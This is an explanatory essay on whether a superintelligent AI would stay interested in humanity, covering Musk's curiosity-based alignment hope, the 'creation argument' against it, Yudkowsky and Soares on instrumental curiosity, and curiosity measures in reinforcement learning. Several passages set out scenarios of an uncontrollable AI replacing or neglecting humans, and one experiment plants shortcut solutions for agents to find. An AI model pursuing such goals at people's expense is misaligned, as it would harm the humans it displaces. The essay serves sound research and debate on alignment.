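# Would a superintelligent AI find the existing world less interesting than what it can make?

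## The hope that humans are interesting, and the reply to it

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including science and engineering. No such system exists yet. Some people who expect one to be built hope it would preserve humanity because humans are interesting. The most prominent is Elon Musk, who launched the AI company xAI in 2023 and now runs it as part of SpaceX. His hope and the main reply to it both appeared in an exchange in February 2026.

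The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, interviewed Musk together (on 5 February, according to Fortune, 2026). Musk said that xAI's mission is to understand the universe. He argued that an AI that kept to this mission would be curious about everything in the universe, so it would want to see how humanity develops. He called Mars "kind of boring" because it is a lot of rocks, and said a future without people would be boring in the same way. Patel asked whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk answered that we are more interesting than rocks. Patel replied, "But we're not as interesting as the thing it could turn us into, right?"

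Musk had compared humanity with what would be left if it were gone, while Patel compared it with what a very capable engineer could put in its place, which is a much harder standard for humanity to meet. Musk replied that a few more identical robots would be a poor exchange for humanity, but he assumes that the AI would build only one kind of robot.

### Musk's claim from 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 Musk told Tucker Carlson of Fox News that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of it. He repeated the argument in a talk on Twitter on 14 July 2023, when he launched xAI. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports that he said the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He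 added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system put together are probably less interesting than humans.

Nine days earlier, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike of OpenAI had written that nobody knew how to steer or control a superintelligent AI. Musk offered curiosity as a way around that problem. According to Scott Alexander, who quoted his remarks at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Musk said curiosity was a better bet than programming morality into a machine, which would raise the question of whose morality to use. Musk also worried that a system with a precise notion of good would have everything it needed to do the opposite. He called curiosity the best thing he could come up with, and he has remained modest about the plan since.

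In an interview on Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, which The Singju Post dates to 6 January 2026, Musk said that truth, curiosity and a sense of beauty matter in an AI. He thought curiosity "will foster any form of sentience". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Responds to Claims That AI Will Threaten Humanity Like Terminator* quotes a post in which he named curiosity about deeper truth and the appreciation of beauty as the goals of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The phrase "any form of sentience" is broader than the 2023 wording but gives people less assurance, because an AI could satisfy it by fostering sentient beings of its own design.

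Musk gave the longest chain of reasoning in the February interview. To understand the universe, he said, a mind has to be curious and exist, so it should want intelligence to spread and last. He included humanity as a corollary, because a curious mind would ask, among other things, where humanity will go. Patel objected that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans look like three separate aims. Musk replied that understanding requires intelligence, and probably consciousness, and that more of each and different types of each are worth having. That may connect the first two aims, but it does much less to support the third, because it gives no reason to favor human minds over the many other types an AI might create. Musk did say that these are probabilities, not certainties, and that trying to build such an AI is better than not trying.

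Musk relies heavily on this argument because he has given up on keeping AI under control. He told Patel that if silicon intelligence comes to exceed biological intelligence a millionfold, it would be foolish to assume that people could stay in control. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays a report that he called uncontrollable AI inevitable that summer when speaking to the staff of Cursor, a maker of coding tools that SpaceX had bought. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reports that he told the editor of *The Economist* in July that his "philosophical conclusion" had moved from fear to optimism. To be optimistic while expecting to lose control, Musk needs a reason to think that the AI will leave people alone, and the main reason he gives is its curiosity.

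The latest version of this hope appears to be the one Musk gave the biographer Walter Isaacson for a new podcast. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) announced the first episode for 20 October 2026, and 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese report from December, adds that the two men had recorded it on 6 August. According to 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese translation of the conversation, Musk said that a curious AI would be willing to foster humans to see what they turn into, and that a humanity living on several planets is more interesting than a universe with no humans in it. He also said that a superintelligence would most likely not care about us, much as people do not manage the lives of chimpanzees in the forest. Taken literally, the two remarks conflict, since an AI that does not care about people has no reason to foster them. But he was answering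 a question about whether machines would rule over people, so he may have meant only that a superintelligence would have no interest in governing us. Asked about control, he said, "So I hope the AI is nice to us," which Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* quotes in English.

Over three years, Musk has changed what curiosity is supposed to protect and how sure he is of staying in control, but his comparison has hardly changed. He compared humanity with asteroids in 2023, with the rocks of Mars in February 2026 and with an empty universe in October, and each time humanity was easily the more interesting. When Patel suggested a different rival, Musk treated it as more of the same robot.

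### Found things, made things and what it is to optimise

Patel's question requires a distinction between found things and made things. A found thing is any existing thing that the AI did not make, including forests and moons as well as human creations such as cities, poems and cultures. A made thing is anything the AI creates on purpose, whether physical, biological or simulated, even if it starts from found things. If an AI rebuilt human beings into something else, the result would therefore be a made thing. Patel had this case in mind when he spoke of what the AI could turn us into.

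Musk also argued to both Patel and Isaacson that if our world is a simulation, whoever runs it will switch off dull simulations, so the ones that keep running will be interesting. He evidently takes this as support for his general outlook. But the simulators in his story built the worlds they are watching. To them, our world is one of their own creations, so the story is no evidence that an intelligent maker prefers what it finds to what it makes.

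Optimising a thing for a purpose means changing it, or choosing among versions of it, because some versions serve the purpose better. Wheat, for example, descends from wild grasses whose brittle ears fall apart when ripe and scatter the grain, which helps the grass sow itself but makes it hard to harvest. Early farmers gathered a larger share of the grain from the few plants whose ears held together, and sowed some of it again. Over many generations, this produced a plant whose ears stay whole until someone threshes them. Later breeders deliberately selected for heavier grain, shorter stems that do not topple over, and flour that makes good bread, so people who want bread now have no reason to look for the wild grass.

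But natural selection had fitted the wild grass closely to spreading its own seed, and the grass does this better than modern wheat, which does poorly when nobody sows it. The breeders produced a plant that is better for bread, not one that is better in an absolute sense. The wild grass is worse for bread because nothing in its history had anything to do with making it.

The same is true of people and what they have made. Evolution shaped human bodies and minds, and people shaped languages and cities, for many purposes, but none of these was to interest a mind that did not yet exist.

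### The creation argument

With these terms the reply to Musk can take the form of an argument, which may as well be called the creation argument:

1. The AI has some standard by which it finds things interesting or useful.
2. Nothing shaped found things to meet that standard.
3. The AI can make things that it shapes to meet that standard.
4. So the best made things meet the standard better than the best found things do.
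5. So understanding found things becomes relatively unimportant to the AI.

Several of Musk's critics have made parts of this argument. Three days after xAI's launch, Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten whether humans are more interesting than sentient lizard-people, and what the AI would do if they aren't. He added that even if humans were more interesting at first, the lizard-people would sound more attractive after the AI had studied humans for a thousand years. Patel asked his question in 2026, and soon afterwards the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, whether nothing more interesting than us could be created. He also argued that Musk was making the wrong comparisons, because predicting what an AI would seek out requires considering the best thing available to it, and showing that humans are better than a few trivial alternatives is very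 little help with that.

Premise 1 is deliberately loose. It covers both an AI that wants to know about things for their own sake (a final interest) and one that wants the knowledge only because it helps with some other goal (an instrumental interest). It also leaves open what counts as interesting, as Musk himself does. Zvi points out that Musk slides between an AI that wants to understand the universe and an AI that wants an interesting universe to look at. These aims soon conflict, because the easiest way to predict correctly where humanity will go is to stop it from developing any further.

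Premise 2 looks obvious for moons but is less certain for human culture. Novelists write to interest readers, and if an AI learned its standard of interest from human writing, then people have been making things to meet something like that standard for thousands of years. This narrows the gap between what the AI would find and what it could make, and the more closely its tastes resemble ours, the narrower the gap. I don't expect the gap to close, because novelists write for readers with human memories and lifespans, while an AI could tailor its writing to itself.

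Premise 3 nearly follows from the definition of superintelligence, which includes being far better than people at engineering. But an AI with that ability might still be unable to make some things, and a world with a four-billion-year history of life may be among the harder things to make.

Premises 2 and 3 do not strictly entail 4, because a thing that nobody shaped for a purpose can still be the best there is. No one designed silver to carry electricity, yet no alloy that metallurgists have produced conducts better at room temperature. Such luck is most likely where there are few options, as with metals. Where the range of possible things is enormous, as with organisms, minds or stories, it would be odd if the best of them by some new standard already existed. Another argument for 4 is that an AI that could copy any found thing could also improve the copy, so the best thing it could make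 would be at least as good as the best thing it could find. This argument fails only where the standard depends on something a copy lacks, such as being the original or being a record of what actually happened.

The word "relatively" matters in 5 because the conclusion is about rank, and something can rank low and still be kept. Breeders who have bred excellent wheat still keep seed from its wild relatives, and Patel himself went on to sketch a future in which the AI makes a million varieties of robot and sends them to other stars while humans stay on Earth.

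### Three questions that run together

In a 2023 remark that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Musk says that a maximally curious AI will be "pro-humanity" because humanity is "much more interesting than not". This claim combines answers to three different questions.

Musk assumes that a superintelligence would be interested in things because its builders could make it curious. Alexander doubted that they could. Training rewards an AI for behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training.

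Patel asked whether the things a superintelligent AI finds would hold its interest against the things it could make. Of the three questions, this is the only one that the creation argument addresses. With "than not", Musk answers a related question, whether humanity is more interesting than its absence, and he is very likely right that it is.

Shin, reporting on the launch, thought a maximally curious superintelligence would probably find humanity interesting, but she was not reassured that its interest would be good for us. She recalled a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer kills all but five people and keeps those five alive to torment them.

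Musk's hope is justified only if the answer to all three questions is yes, so the creation argument defeats it if the answer to the second is no. Refuting that argument would not be enough to justify the hope, because the answer to the first or third question could still be no. Even if the argument is sound, a superintelligence might keep people for reasons unrelated to interest. The second and third questions also interact, which neither side discusses at length. If being studied by a superintelligence would be a bad fate, as Alexander and Shin both suspect, people might be safer with an AI that soon found better things to study.

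## Whether a superintelligence would be curious at all

The creation argument starts from an AI that has some standard for what is interesting or useful. Musk makes the stronger assumption that a superintelligence would be curious in roughly the way people are. Whether he is right depends on why it would want to know things.

### Two reasons to want to know

A retired clerk who reads about the Hittites every evening just to know about them has a final interest in them, and would keep reading even if he were sure nothing would come of it. A surveyor who tests the soil under a planned bridge has an instrumental interest in the soil, and stops testing once she knows which foundations to use. Because both investigate, they look much alike to an observer until further knowledge stops being useful.

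Decision theorists measure instrumental interest by the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it decides. It equals the expected payoff of deciding after learning, minus the expected payoff of deciding now:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y]\Big] - \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

Here *a* is an action the agent could take, *U(a)* is the payoff of that action, and *y* is the answer the agent would get if it looked. The first term is the payoff the agent expects if it sees the answer before picking its best action, averaged over the possible answers according to how probable the agent thinks each one is. The second term is the payoff it expects if it picks its best action without looking. The difference is the value of looking, and it is never negative, because an agent that reasons correctly can always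 ignore what it learns. But looking takes time and effort, so the agent should look only when the value justifies them. The value is zero when no possible answer would change what the agent does. For example, the soil test has no value to the surveyor if the bridge will stand on deep piles whatever the soil is like.

### The argument that curiosity is not convergent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, think a superintelligence would most likely have only instrumental interest. They argue this in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A trait is convergent if capable minds tend to acquire it whatever their goals are.

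Yudkowsky and Soares accept that any capable mind has to investigate what it does not understand, since otherwise it could not predict or steer the world. People feel the pull of a question, enjoy answering it, and approve of themselves for having asked. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the enjoyment and approval as extras that the human brain happens to attach to the pull. They argue that a mind without these extras would not need to add them to avoid missing crucial facts, because estimating the value of information would also lead it to investigate. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* makes the same point, but grants that such a mind must sometimes act as curious people do.

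Some discoveries seem to be beyond any such estimate. Suppose you dig up an odd patch of ground out of curiosity, with no reason to think it matters, and find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that evolution built the urge to dig into our instincts, and that it reflects a long record of what has been worth investigating. People get very curious about a squawking noise in the bathroom, a little curious about discolored ground, and not at all curious about waking up with their hand still attached to their wrist. A mind without the feeling could study the same record and draw a policy from it. It would always check the squawk, check the ground when digging takes little effort, and revise the policy as results came in. The textbook formula sums over particular answers, but such a mind could also estimate how often a class of information turns out to be useful for reasons nobody could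 have predicted.

They also think human curiosity is poorly matched to what is worth knowing. For a long time people were content to explain lightning by an angry Thor, and students today are often bored by the mathematics that really explains it, although it is far more useful.

Telling a mind without curiosity how pleasant curiosity is would not persuade it to become curious. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that if it changed itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and would never want to change back. But it can also predict that it would then make fewer cubes, and it declines because it judges the change by its current goals. They say the same of curiosity, which would appeal to this AI about as much as a pill that made you love opening car doors would appeal to you.

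Yudkowsky and Soares say that even an AI that started with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. That is plausible if the AI values only what the drive gets it. But an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would, like the cube-maker, judge the change by its current goals and decline it. This reasoning gives good grounds for thinking that a superintelligence would not reason its way into a final interest, but it leaves open whether training might already have given it one. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, and say that language models may end up wanting some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

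### The cheesecake example

Their cheesecake example shows that an agent can explore extensively without any love of novelty. A superintelligence wants to consume as many cheesecakes as possible, weighted by tastiness, and can learn how tasty a cheesecake is only by trying it. With a billion galaxies available, it might spend its first million years using up one of them to try every plausible kind of cheesecake, never repeating a kind, until the expected gain from another trial became negligible. Then it would switch all at once to the best kind it had found and make only that until the end of time.

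Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a superintelligence that wants cheesecake because a simple goal makes the best strategy easy to see, though they don't expect a real one to want this. This AI explores far more than humanity ever has, yet it spends only a billionth of its resources on exploration. Anyone who watched it during the first million years would have thought it loved variety. Similarly, an AI that eagerly studied people for as long as it could learn from them would look like the curious AI that Musk hopes for.

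The AI is right to stop trying new cheesecakes because its taste never changes and it can tell which ones are plausible, so it knows when it has tried all of those. A scientist seldom knows when every plausible idea in a field has been tried.

### Discoveries that nobody could have priced

In the 1960s Thomas Brock and Hudson Freeze isolated a bacterium from a hot spring in Yellowstone National Park. About twenty years later, a heat-resistant enzyme from that bacterium made it practical to copy DNA automatically, which is now routine in medicine and forensics. Nobody could have calculated this benefit in the 1960s, because the copying method did not yet exist.

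Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a policy of sampling strange organisms in strange places would have led to the same bacterium. But such a policy depends on a track record, and the least foreseeable discoveries may come from places that have none. A system with a standing drive to look doesn't have to estimate whether looking will be worthwhile. That advantage matters a great deal to a weak or inexperienced system, but much less to a superintelligence that already knows how discoveries tend to happen.

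The objection gives even a weak system a reason to explore without a payoff in sight, but not a reason to care about what it finds. An AI could set aside a share of its resources for such searches and cut that share if they stopped producing anything useful. Still, the objection suggests how an AI might come to find things interesting for their own sake. A system in training is bad at estimating what will be worth knowing, so a drive to explore would help it. That drive might persist after the system no longer needed it, much as human curiosity has outlasted the conditions in which it evolved.

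### What language models pick up from human writing

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Grok, learn by predicting text. Most of that text was written by people, who tend to write about what fascinates them, so a model could absorb some of their fascination along with the facts.

Language models write as if they were curious when they are left without a task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run, and told them they could do what they wanted. In seven of the 18 runs, the model set itself a project, such as designing a search algorithm based on ants that leave warning scents. In the other 11, it experimented on its own behavior or philosophized about its nature. However, the prompt described each model as "designed for continuous exploration", so the models were doing what it suggested. They also had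 little to explore except themselves, because their only tools were a memory store and a way to message the operator.

What a model writes is weak evidence of whether it is curious. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) found that models express curiosity most like people in Western countries, and that further training could close up to half of the gap between models and people. Such training teaches a model how curious people write, but doesn't necessarily change what it would make an effort to learn. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) uses a language model to judge the questions that other models ask people, and warns that the judge may mistake uncertainty, or simply continuing a task, for curiosity.

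Letting a model choose what to learn and then testing what it has learned is more informative. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player picks one of six potions, tries two or four ingredients in some order, and finds out whether the recipe is right. A surprise test on all six potions follows. The 175 human players received nothing extra for learning the recipes, so they were learning largely for the sake of it. Each model played the game 50 times.

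| Player | Correct while playing | Correct on the surprise test | Chose the same potion as on the turn before |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |

GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe, stopped exploring, and brewed it again and again. If only successful brews count, this was the right choice, because learning the other five recipes would not have led to more of them. People gave up successful brews to learn the other recipes. GPT-5 played with minimal reasoning, but when Molinaro and colleagues had it think through each choice, its test score rose only to 32%.

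Gemini 2.5 Pro learned almost everything, so a model trained largely on human writing can explore at least as thoroughly as people do. But we can't tell from its scores whether it was curious about the recipes or had read about enough games and experiments to expect a test. All these models date from 2025, and later models may play differently.

Some agents (language models that act through software tools) also ignore surprises that would help them. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In 97.5% of runs on AppWorld, a set of everyday digital chores, the model gpt-oss-120b saw a note that a certain command would return the full solution, but it used the command in only 0.5% of runs. When agents passed over a solution, their recorded reasoning did not mention it, so scruples about cheating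 do not seem to be the reason. With more reasoning, the same model's use of the planted solution on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, rose from 11% of runs to 37%.

A mind that valued knowledge only as a means would have used that command every time, since almost nothing else it could learn would have helped it more. So this experiment shows that the agents lacked competence, but it provides little evidence about whether they have any interest in discovery for its own sake. A superintelligence would not have this weakness, but it would not need to enjoy discovery to avoid it.

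### Training for curiosity on purpose

Developers can reward exploration directly instead of waiting for curiosity to emerge. One practical reason to do so is that training agents only to complete tasks can reduce exploration, as Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Leap*. They put agents into three simulated worlds, including a household and a crafting game, and told them to gather as much useful information as they could in at most 100 steps. Each agent's score was the share of a fixed list of places, objects and possible actions that it discovered. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 89.5% and GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3%. The small model Qwen3-4B averaged 28.5%, which fell to 18.8% after training that rewarded only completed tasks.

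Ye and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on one exploration run for every five task runs, using the discovery score as the reward for exploring. The model trained to explore completed 77.2% of its tasks, compared with 73.9% for a version trained only on tasks. Its completion rate rose to 79.5% when it could look around before receiving the task. These are modest gains for a small model in simple worlds, but if they hold for larger systems, competition will push developers to reward exploration.

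Training does not always work. Engländer and colleagues tried three ways of training agents to act on unexpected things they found, and none helped. Their agents learned from example runs, while Ye and colleagues rewarded discoveries directly, which may explain why the results differed. But it is also easier to cover a list of places and objects than to notice that something unexpected matters.

Bonuses for novelty or curiosity are already common in training language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists them among five strategies for getting models to explore. *CDE* (2025) reports that a curiosity bonus made models more accurate on mathematics problems. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object that this bonus rewards a model for producing text to which it assigns low probability, which does not require learning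 anything about the world. They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its surroundings will respond, improves those predictions as it acts, chooses actions by how much it expects to learn from them, and keeps what it has learned. They argue that most current agents do not meet this standard because they only try varied actions, though a few research systems come close.

An agent could meet the whole standard and still value what it learned only as a means to other goals. Amayuelas and colleagues propose testing whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions when both serve its task about equally well. An agent that expected to need the information later would pass this test as easily as one that simply wanted to know. Alexander's doubt about xAI's plan applies here too, since many different goals would lead an agent to explore.

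### What each kind of interest means for found things

Premise 1 holds in either case, since even the cube-maker has a standard. But a mind with purely instrumental interest cares about a found thing only to the extent that knowing about it serves its goals. The cube-maker would study people for as long as they might get in its way or know a better method of refining titanium. Once no further fact about people could change its plans, it would lose interest in them, however much about them remained unknown.

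A mind with a final interest might go on studying people long after that, but only if it was curious about people in particular. Ye and colleagues trained agents by rewarding them for exploring simulated worlds that other researchers had built. An artificial world would satisfy that kind of drive as well as the existing one, and possibly better, since its maker can put as many things to discover in it as they like. Musk's hope depends on a final interest in this world and its people, which none of these training methods is designed to produce.

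## How interest can be measured, and when it runs out

If a superintelligence did end up interested in this world and its people for their own sake, how long the interest lasted would depend on what the interest responds to. Researchers who build curious agents have had to define this exactly, because they can reward an agent for finding something interesting only if they can calculate how interesting it is. Their main measures are prediction error, information gain and compression progress.

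An invented example shows the differences. An AI watches a screen of random static, a clock that it fully understands, and a strange machine that it half understands. With what it knows at first, it needs 1,000 bits to record what it has seen of the static, 50 for the clock and 800 for the machine. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Spotting a pattern saves bits, because the AI can write the pattern down once and leave out whatever follows from it.) The AI then discovers a rule behind some of the machine's movements, and now needs only 500 bits to record what it has seen of the machine. The static still takes 1,000 bits and the clock 50.

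### Prediction error

The simplest measure rewards an agent for errors in its predictions. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed his first curious systems this way in 1990. He later wrote in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that this design optimistically assumed that a predictor would improve wherever its errors were large.

A common version of the measure is surprisal:

$$\text{surprisal}(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

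Here *x* is what the agent observes and *p(x)* is the probability the agent had assigned to observing it. An event the agent gave a 1 in 2 chance scores 1 bit, and an event it gave a 1 in 1,024 chance scores 10 bits. An efficient record uses about as many bits for each event as the event's surprisal, so the AI's total surprisal is roughly the length of its record.

The static therefore scores 1,000 on prediction error, the machine 800 and the clock 50. The clock rightly comes last, but the static comes first even though the AI can learn nothing from it. The static's lead over the machine also grows as the AI learns how the machine works.

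### Information gain

Information gain is the amount by which an observation changes what the agent believes. If the agent has several hypotheses *h* about how an object works, and then receives data *D*, its gain is

$$\text{IG} = \sum_{h} p(h\mid D)\,\log_2\frac{p(h\mid D)}{p(h)}$$

where *p(h)* is the probability of a hypothesis before the data and *p(h | D)* its probability afterwards. For example, if the AI thinks two rules for the machine are equally likely, and a test raises the first of them to 90%, it gains about 0.53 bits. The next dot of static gains it nothing, provided it already knows that the dots are random, because the dot is unpredictable but leaves that belief as it was. The clock gains it nothing either, since it has no doubts about the clock left to settle.

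So information gain picks out the right object. Its weakness is that the agent can only shift belief among hypotheses it already has. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of pi. Any simple statistical learner will never do better than chance at predicting the next digit, yet a very short program computes them all. An agent without such a program among its hypotheses would treat the digits as noise.

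### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's preferred measure is the number of bits the agent saves when it improves its model of what it has seen:

$$\text{progress} = C(\text{old model},\, \text{data}) - C(\text{new model},\, \text{data})$$

*C* is the length of the full record. Both models have to describe the same data, since otherwise the AI could score by switching to easier data. *C* also has to include the length of the model, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) explain in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. If it did not, the AI could appear to compress the static by storing a copy of it inside the model.

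| Object | Prediction error, before and after study | Information gain | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1,000 bits, then 1,000 | None | 0 bits |
| Clock | 50 bits, then 50 | None | 0 bits |
| Machine | 800 bits, then 500 | Some | 300 bits |

Only the machine is interesting by this measure. Schmidhuber regards scientific discoveries as large steps in compression progress. Newton's law of gravity is short, and it allowed a much shorter description of how falling apples and many other things move. Many of those observations had already been recorded, so a learner can make compression progress just by thinking harder about old data. The formula for information gain leaves out this kind of progress.

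Schmidhuber considers a thing beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting only while the observer is still finding shorter descriptions, so the clock is beautiful but boring. Musk wants Grok to appreciate beauty as well as to be curious, but by this definition an AI might find humanity beautiful because it had little left to learn about us.

Both qualities also depend on the observer. Schmidhuber notes that listeners who know the principles of Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more than those who hear only a jumble. If he is right, we can only say how interesting humanity is to a particular observer. A superintelligence that began as a language model would have been trained to predict human writing, which is closely related to compressing it. It might then have made much of the progress it could ever make in understanding people before it was free to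 choose what to study, though it would still have our cells, our brains and everything nobody wrote down left to study.

### The screen of random images

Researchers had long known that an agent rewarded for prediction error might get stuck watching television static, which they called the noisy-TV problem. Schmidhuber pointed out in 1991 that such an agent would concentrate on whatever it could never predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* by putting a television in the agent's simulated environment.

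Burda and colleagues had first trained agents on 54 games and simulations with prediction error as the only reward, and the agents did surprisingly well. One discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Agents also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. The researchers thought the agents might have succeeded partly because game designers arrange levels so that players who look for novelty make progress.

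Burda and colleagues tested agents in a maze of nine rooms, with the goal in the room farthest from the start. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. Agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The researchers had not noticed this problem in the ordinary games, which contained no such screen.

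The agent held the remote control, so it could surprise itself whenever it liked without learning anything about the maze. A superintelligence would recognise static, but if its final goal were to be surprised, it would keep watching even though it knew it could learn nothing from the screen.

Later researchers tried several solutions to the problem. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, was to count errors as interesting only if they shrink over time. Another method, random network distillation, has the agent predict a fixed network's output for each new image. The network always gives the same output for the same image, so the agent's errors fall as images become familiar. A third method estimates how much of the error is due to chance and subtracts that amount from the reward.

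In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) returned to the idea of rewarding an agent for improving its predictions, encouraged by evidence that people also track how fast they are learning. One network predicts what will happen next, and a second estimates how wrong the first would have been before its latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the current error. In a test with handwritten digits, one image led to a fixed successor and another to a random one. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. The method that subtracts chance error took about 400 steps and favoured the random images for part of that time.

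Hou and colleagues also tested agents in a simulation called Mountain Car, to which they added an action that replaced the agent's view with random numbers. Agents with one of the two kinds of curiosity that Burda and colleagues had tested in the maze reached 91% of the possible states without this distraction and 13% with it. With the new method, the figure fell only from 77% to 67%. Four of the six other methods explored more than the new one when there was no noise. The new method explored the most when there was noise, but its lead over the second-best method was smaller than the variation between its own runs. Hou and colleagues still describe reliable exploration near a noisy screen as an open problem.

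### What a measure can reward that people find dull

If an agent gets stuck staring at a screen, an engineer can fix the measure of interest that caused it. There might be no chance to do so with a superintelligence, and Scott Alexander warns in Astral Codex Ten that most formal definitions of curiosity probably have a similar flaw. If the definition depended on complexity, he wrote, humans would beat moon rocks but random noise would beat humans, and the AI might eventually replace us with noise. He admitted that this was exaggerated, but he suspected that under most definitions, something people would find very boring would score highest.

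Compression progress gives noise a score of zero, so his example doesn't apply to this measure. Neither does another of his cases, in which an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system empties the solar system to make the job easy. Schmidhuber pointed out that an agent that always stays in a dark room soon predicts everything it sees and makes no further progress. An AI that wanted to keep learning would have the same reason not to empty the solar system.

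But the broader suspicion remains, because compression progress measures how many bits are saved, regardless of what they describe. Saving 300 bits in the description of fingerprints counts as much as saving 300 bits in the description of grief. Alexander imagines an AI that finds human fingerprints complex and human cooking simple, so it grows a trillion fingers in vats and leaves people with only sludge to eat. The example is silly, but the formula doesn't rule it out. Yudkowsky has similarly objected to Schmidhuber that a machine could arrange easy progress for itself.

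A builder who wanted the AI to share human tastes could have a language model judge what is interesting, since these models have learned a lot about what people find worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber report that this works in practice. They doubt it would work for a mind very unlike ours, because the AI may learn nothing from what is new to a person. The builder would therefore have to choose between an AI that seeks what people find interesting and one that seeks what it can learn from. Musk's "maximally curious" AI sounds more like the second.

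### Schmidhuber's forecast

Schmidhuber has applied his theory to how interested superintelligent AIs would be in humans. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicted that AIs smarter than humans will be "super interested in us" and in their own origins as long as they do not understand life and civilisation. In the long run, he said, they will be much more interested in others of their kind. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said of life and civilisation, "Once they understand it, they lose interest."

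He agrees with Musk that a curious superintelligence would start out fascinated by people, but disagrees about how long that would last. An AI that valued only compression progress would find us interesting at first, like the machine in the example above. It would lose interest in us, as with the clock, once it could make no further progress.

The second half of the forecast, that AIs will turn to one another, needs more support, and Schmidhuber has given two reasons for it. On the podcast he said other AIs would be the most interesting sources of information, which fits his theory if they are still hard to predict. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued instead that most beings are interested in those similar to themselves, as politicians are in other politicians and frogs in other frogs, because they share goals and can cooperate or compete. This interest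 is instrumental, and understanding them does not end it. A chess player may know a rival's style well and still study his latest games.

His forecast also differs from the creation argument. He expects trillions of different types of AI to compete with one another, and any one of them will have made few or none of the others. Its rivals are therefore mostly part of the existing world, and it could turn its attention from people to them without making anything.

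In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a similar loss of interest on a smaller scale. Scientists have occasionally set up colonies of very happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they had seen, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. Alexander argues that an AI might likewise find human flourishing interesting for a while and then want to learn something else. The scientists in his example were still interested in rats, but they had answered one question and moved on to another, and the rats' comfort had depended on the first. A researcher can therefore stay interested in a subject after losing interest in its welfare.

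### How fast interest fades

A simple model shows how quickly such interest might run out. Let the AI start with *R* bits of progress still to make on some object, and let it make a fraction *f* of whatever remains each year. Its gain after *t* years of study is then

$$G_t = f R\,(1-f)^t$$

If the AI has a million bits left to learn and learns a tenth of the remainder each year, it gains 100,000 bits in the first year. Each year's learning leaves less for the next, so the yearly gain halves roughly every six and a half years. After 50 years it is down to 515 bits, about 0.5% of the first year's gain.

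Now let the object produce *g* bits of new learnable structure every year. The gain becomes

$$G_t = g + (fR - g)(1-f)^t$$

and instead of falling to zero it settles at *g*, the rate of production. The AI ends up learning things just as fast as they appear.

| Years of study so far | Yearly gain if nothing new appears | Yearly gain if 2,000 new bits appear each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
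| 10 | 34,868 | 36,170 |
| 25 | 7,179 | 9,035 |
| 50 | 515 | 2,505 |
| 100 | 3 | 2,003 |

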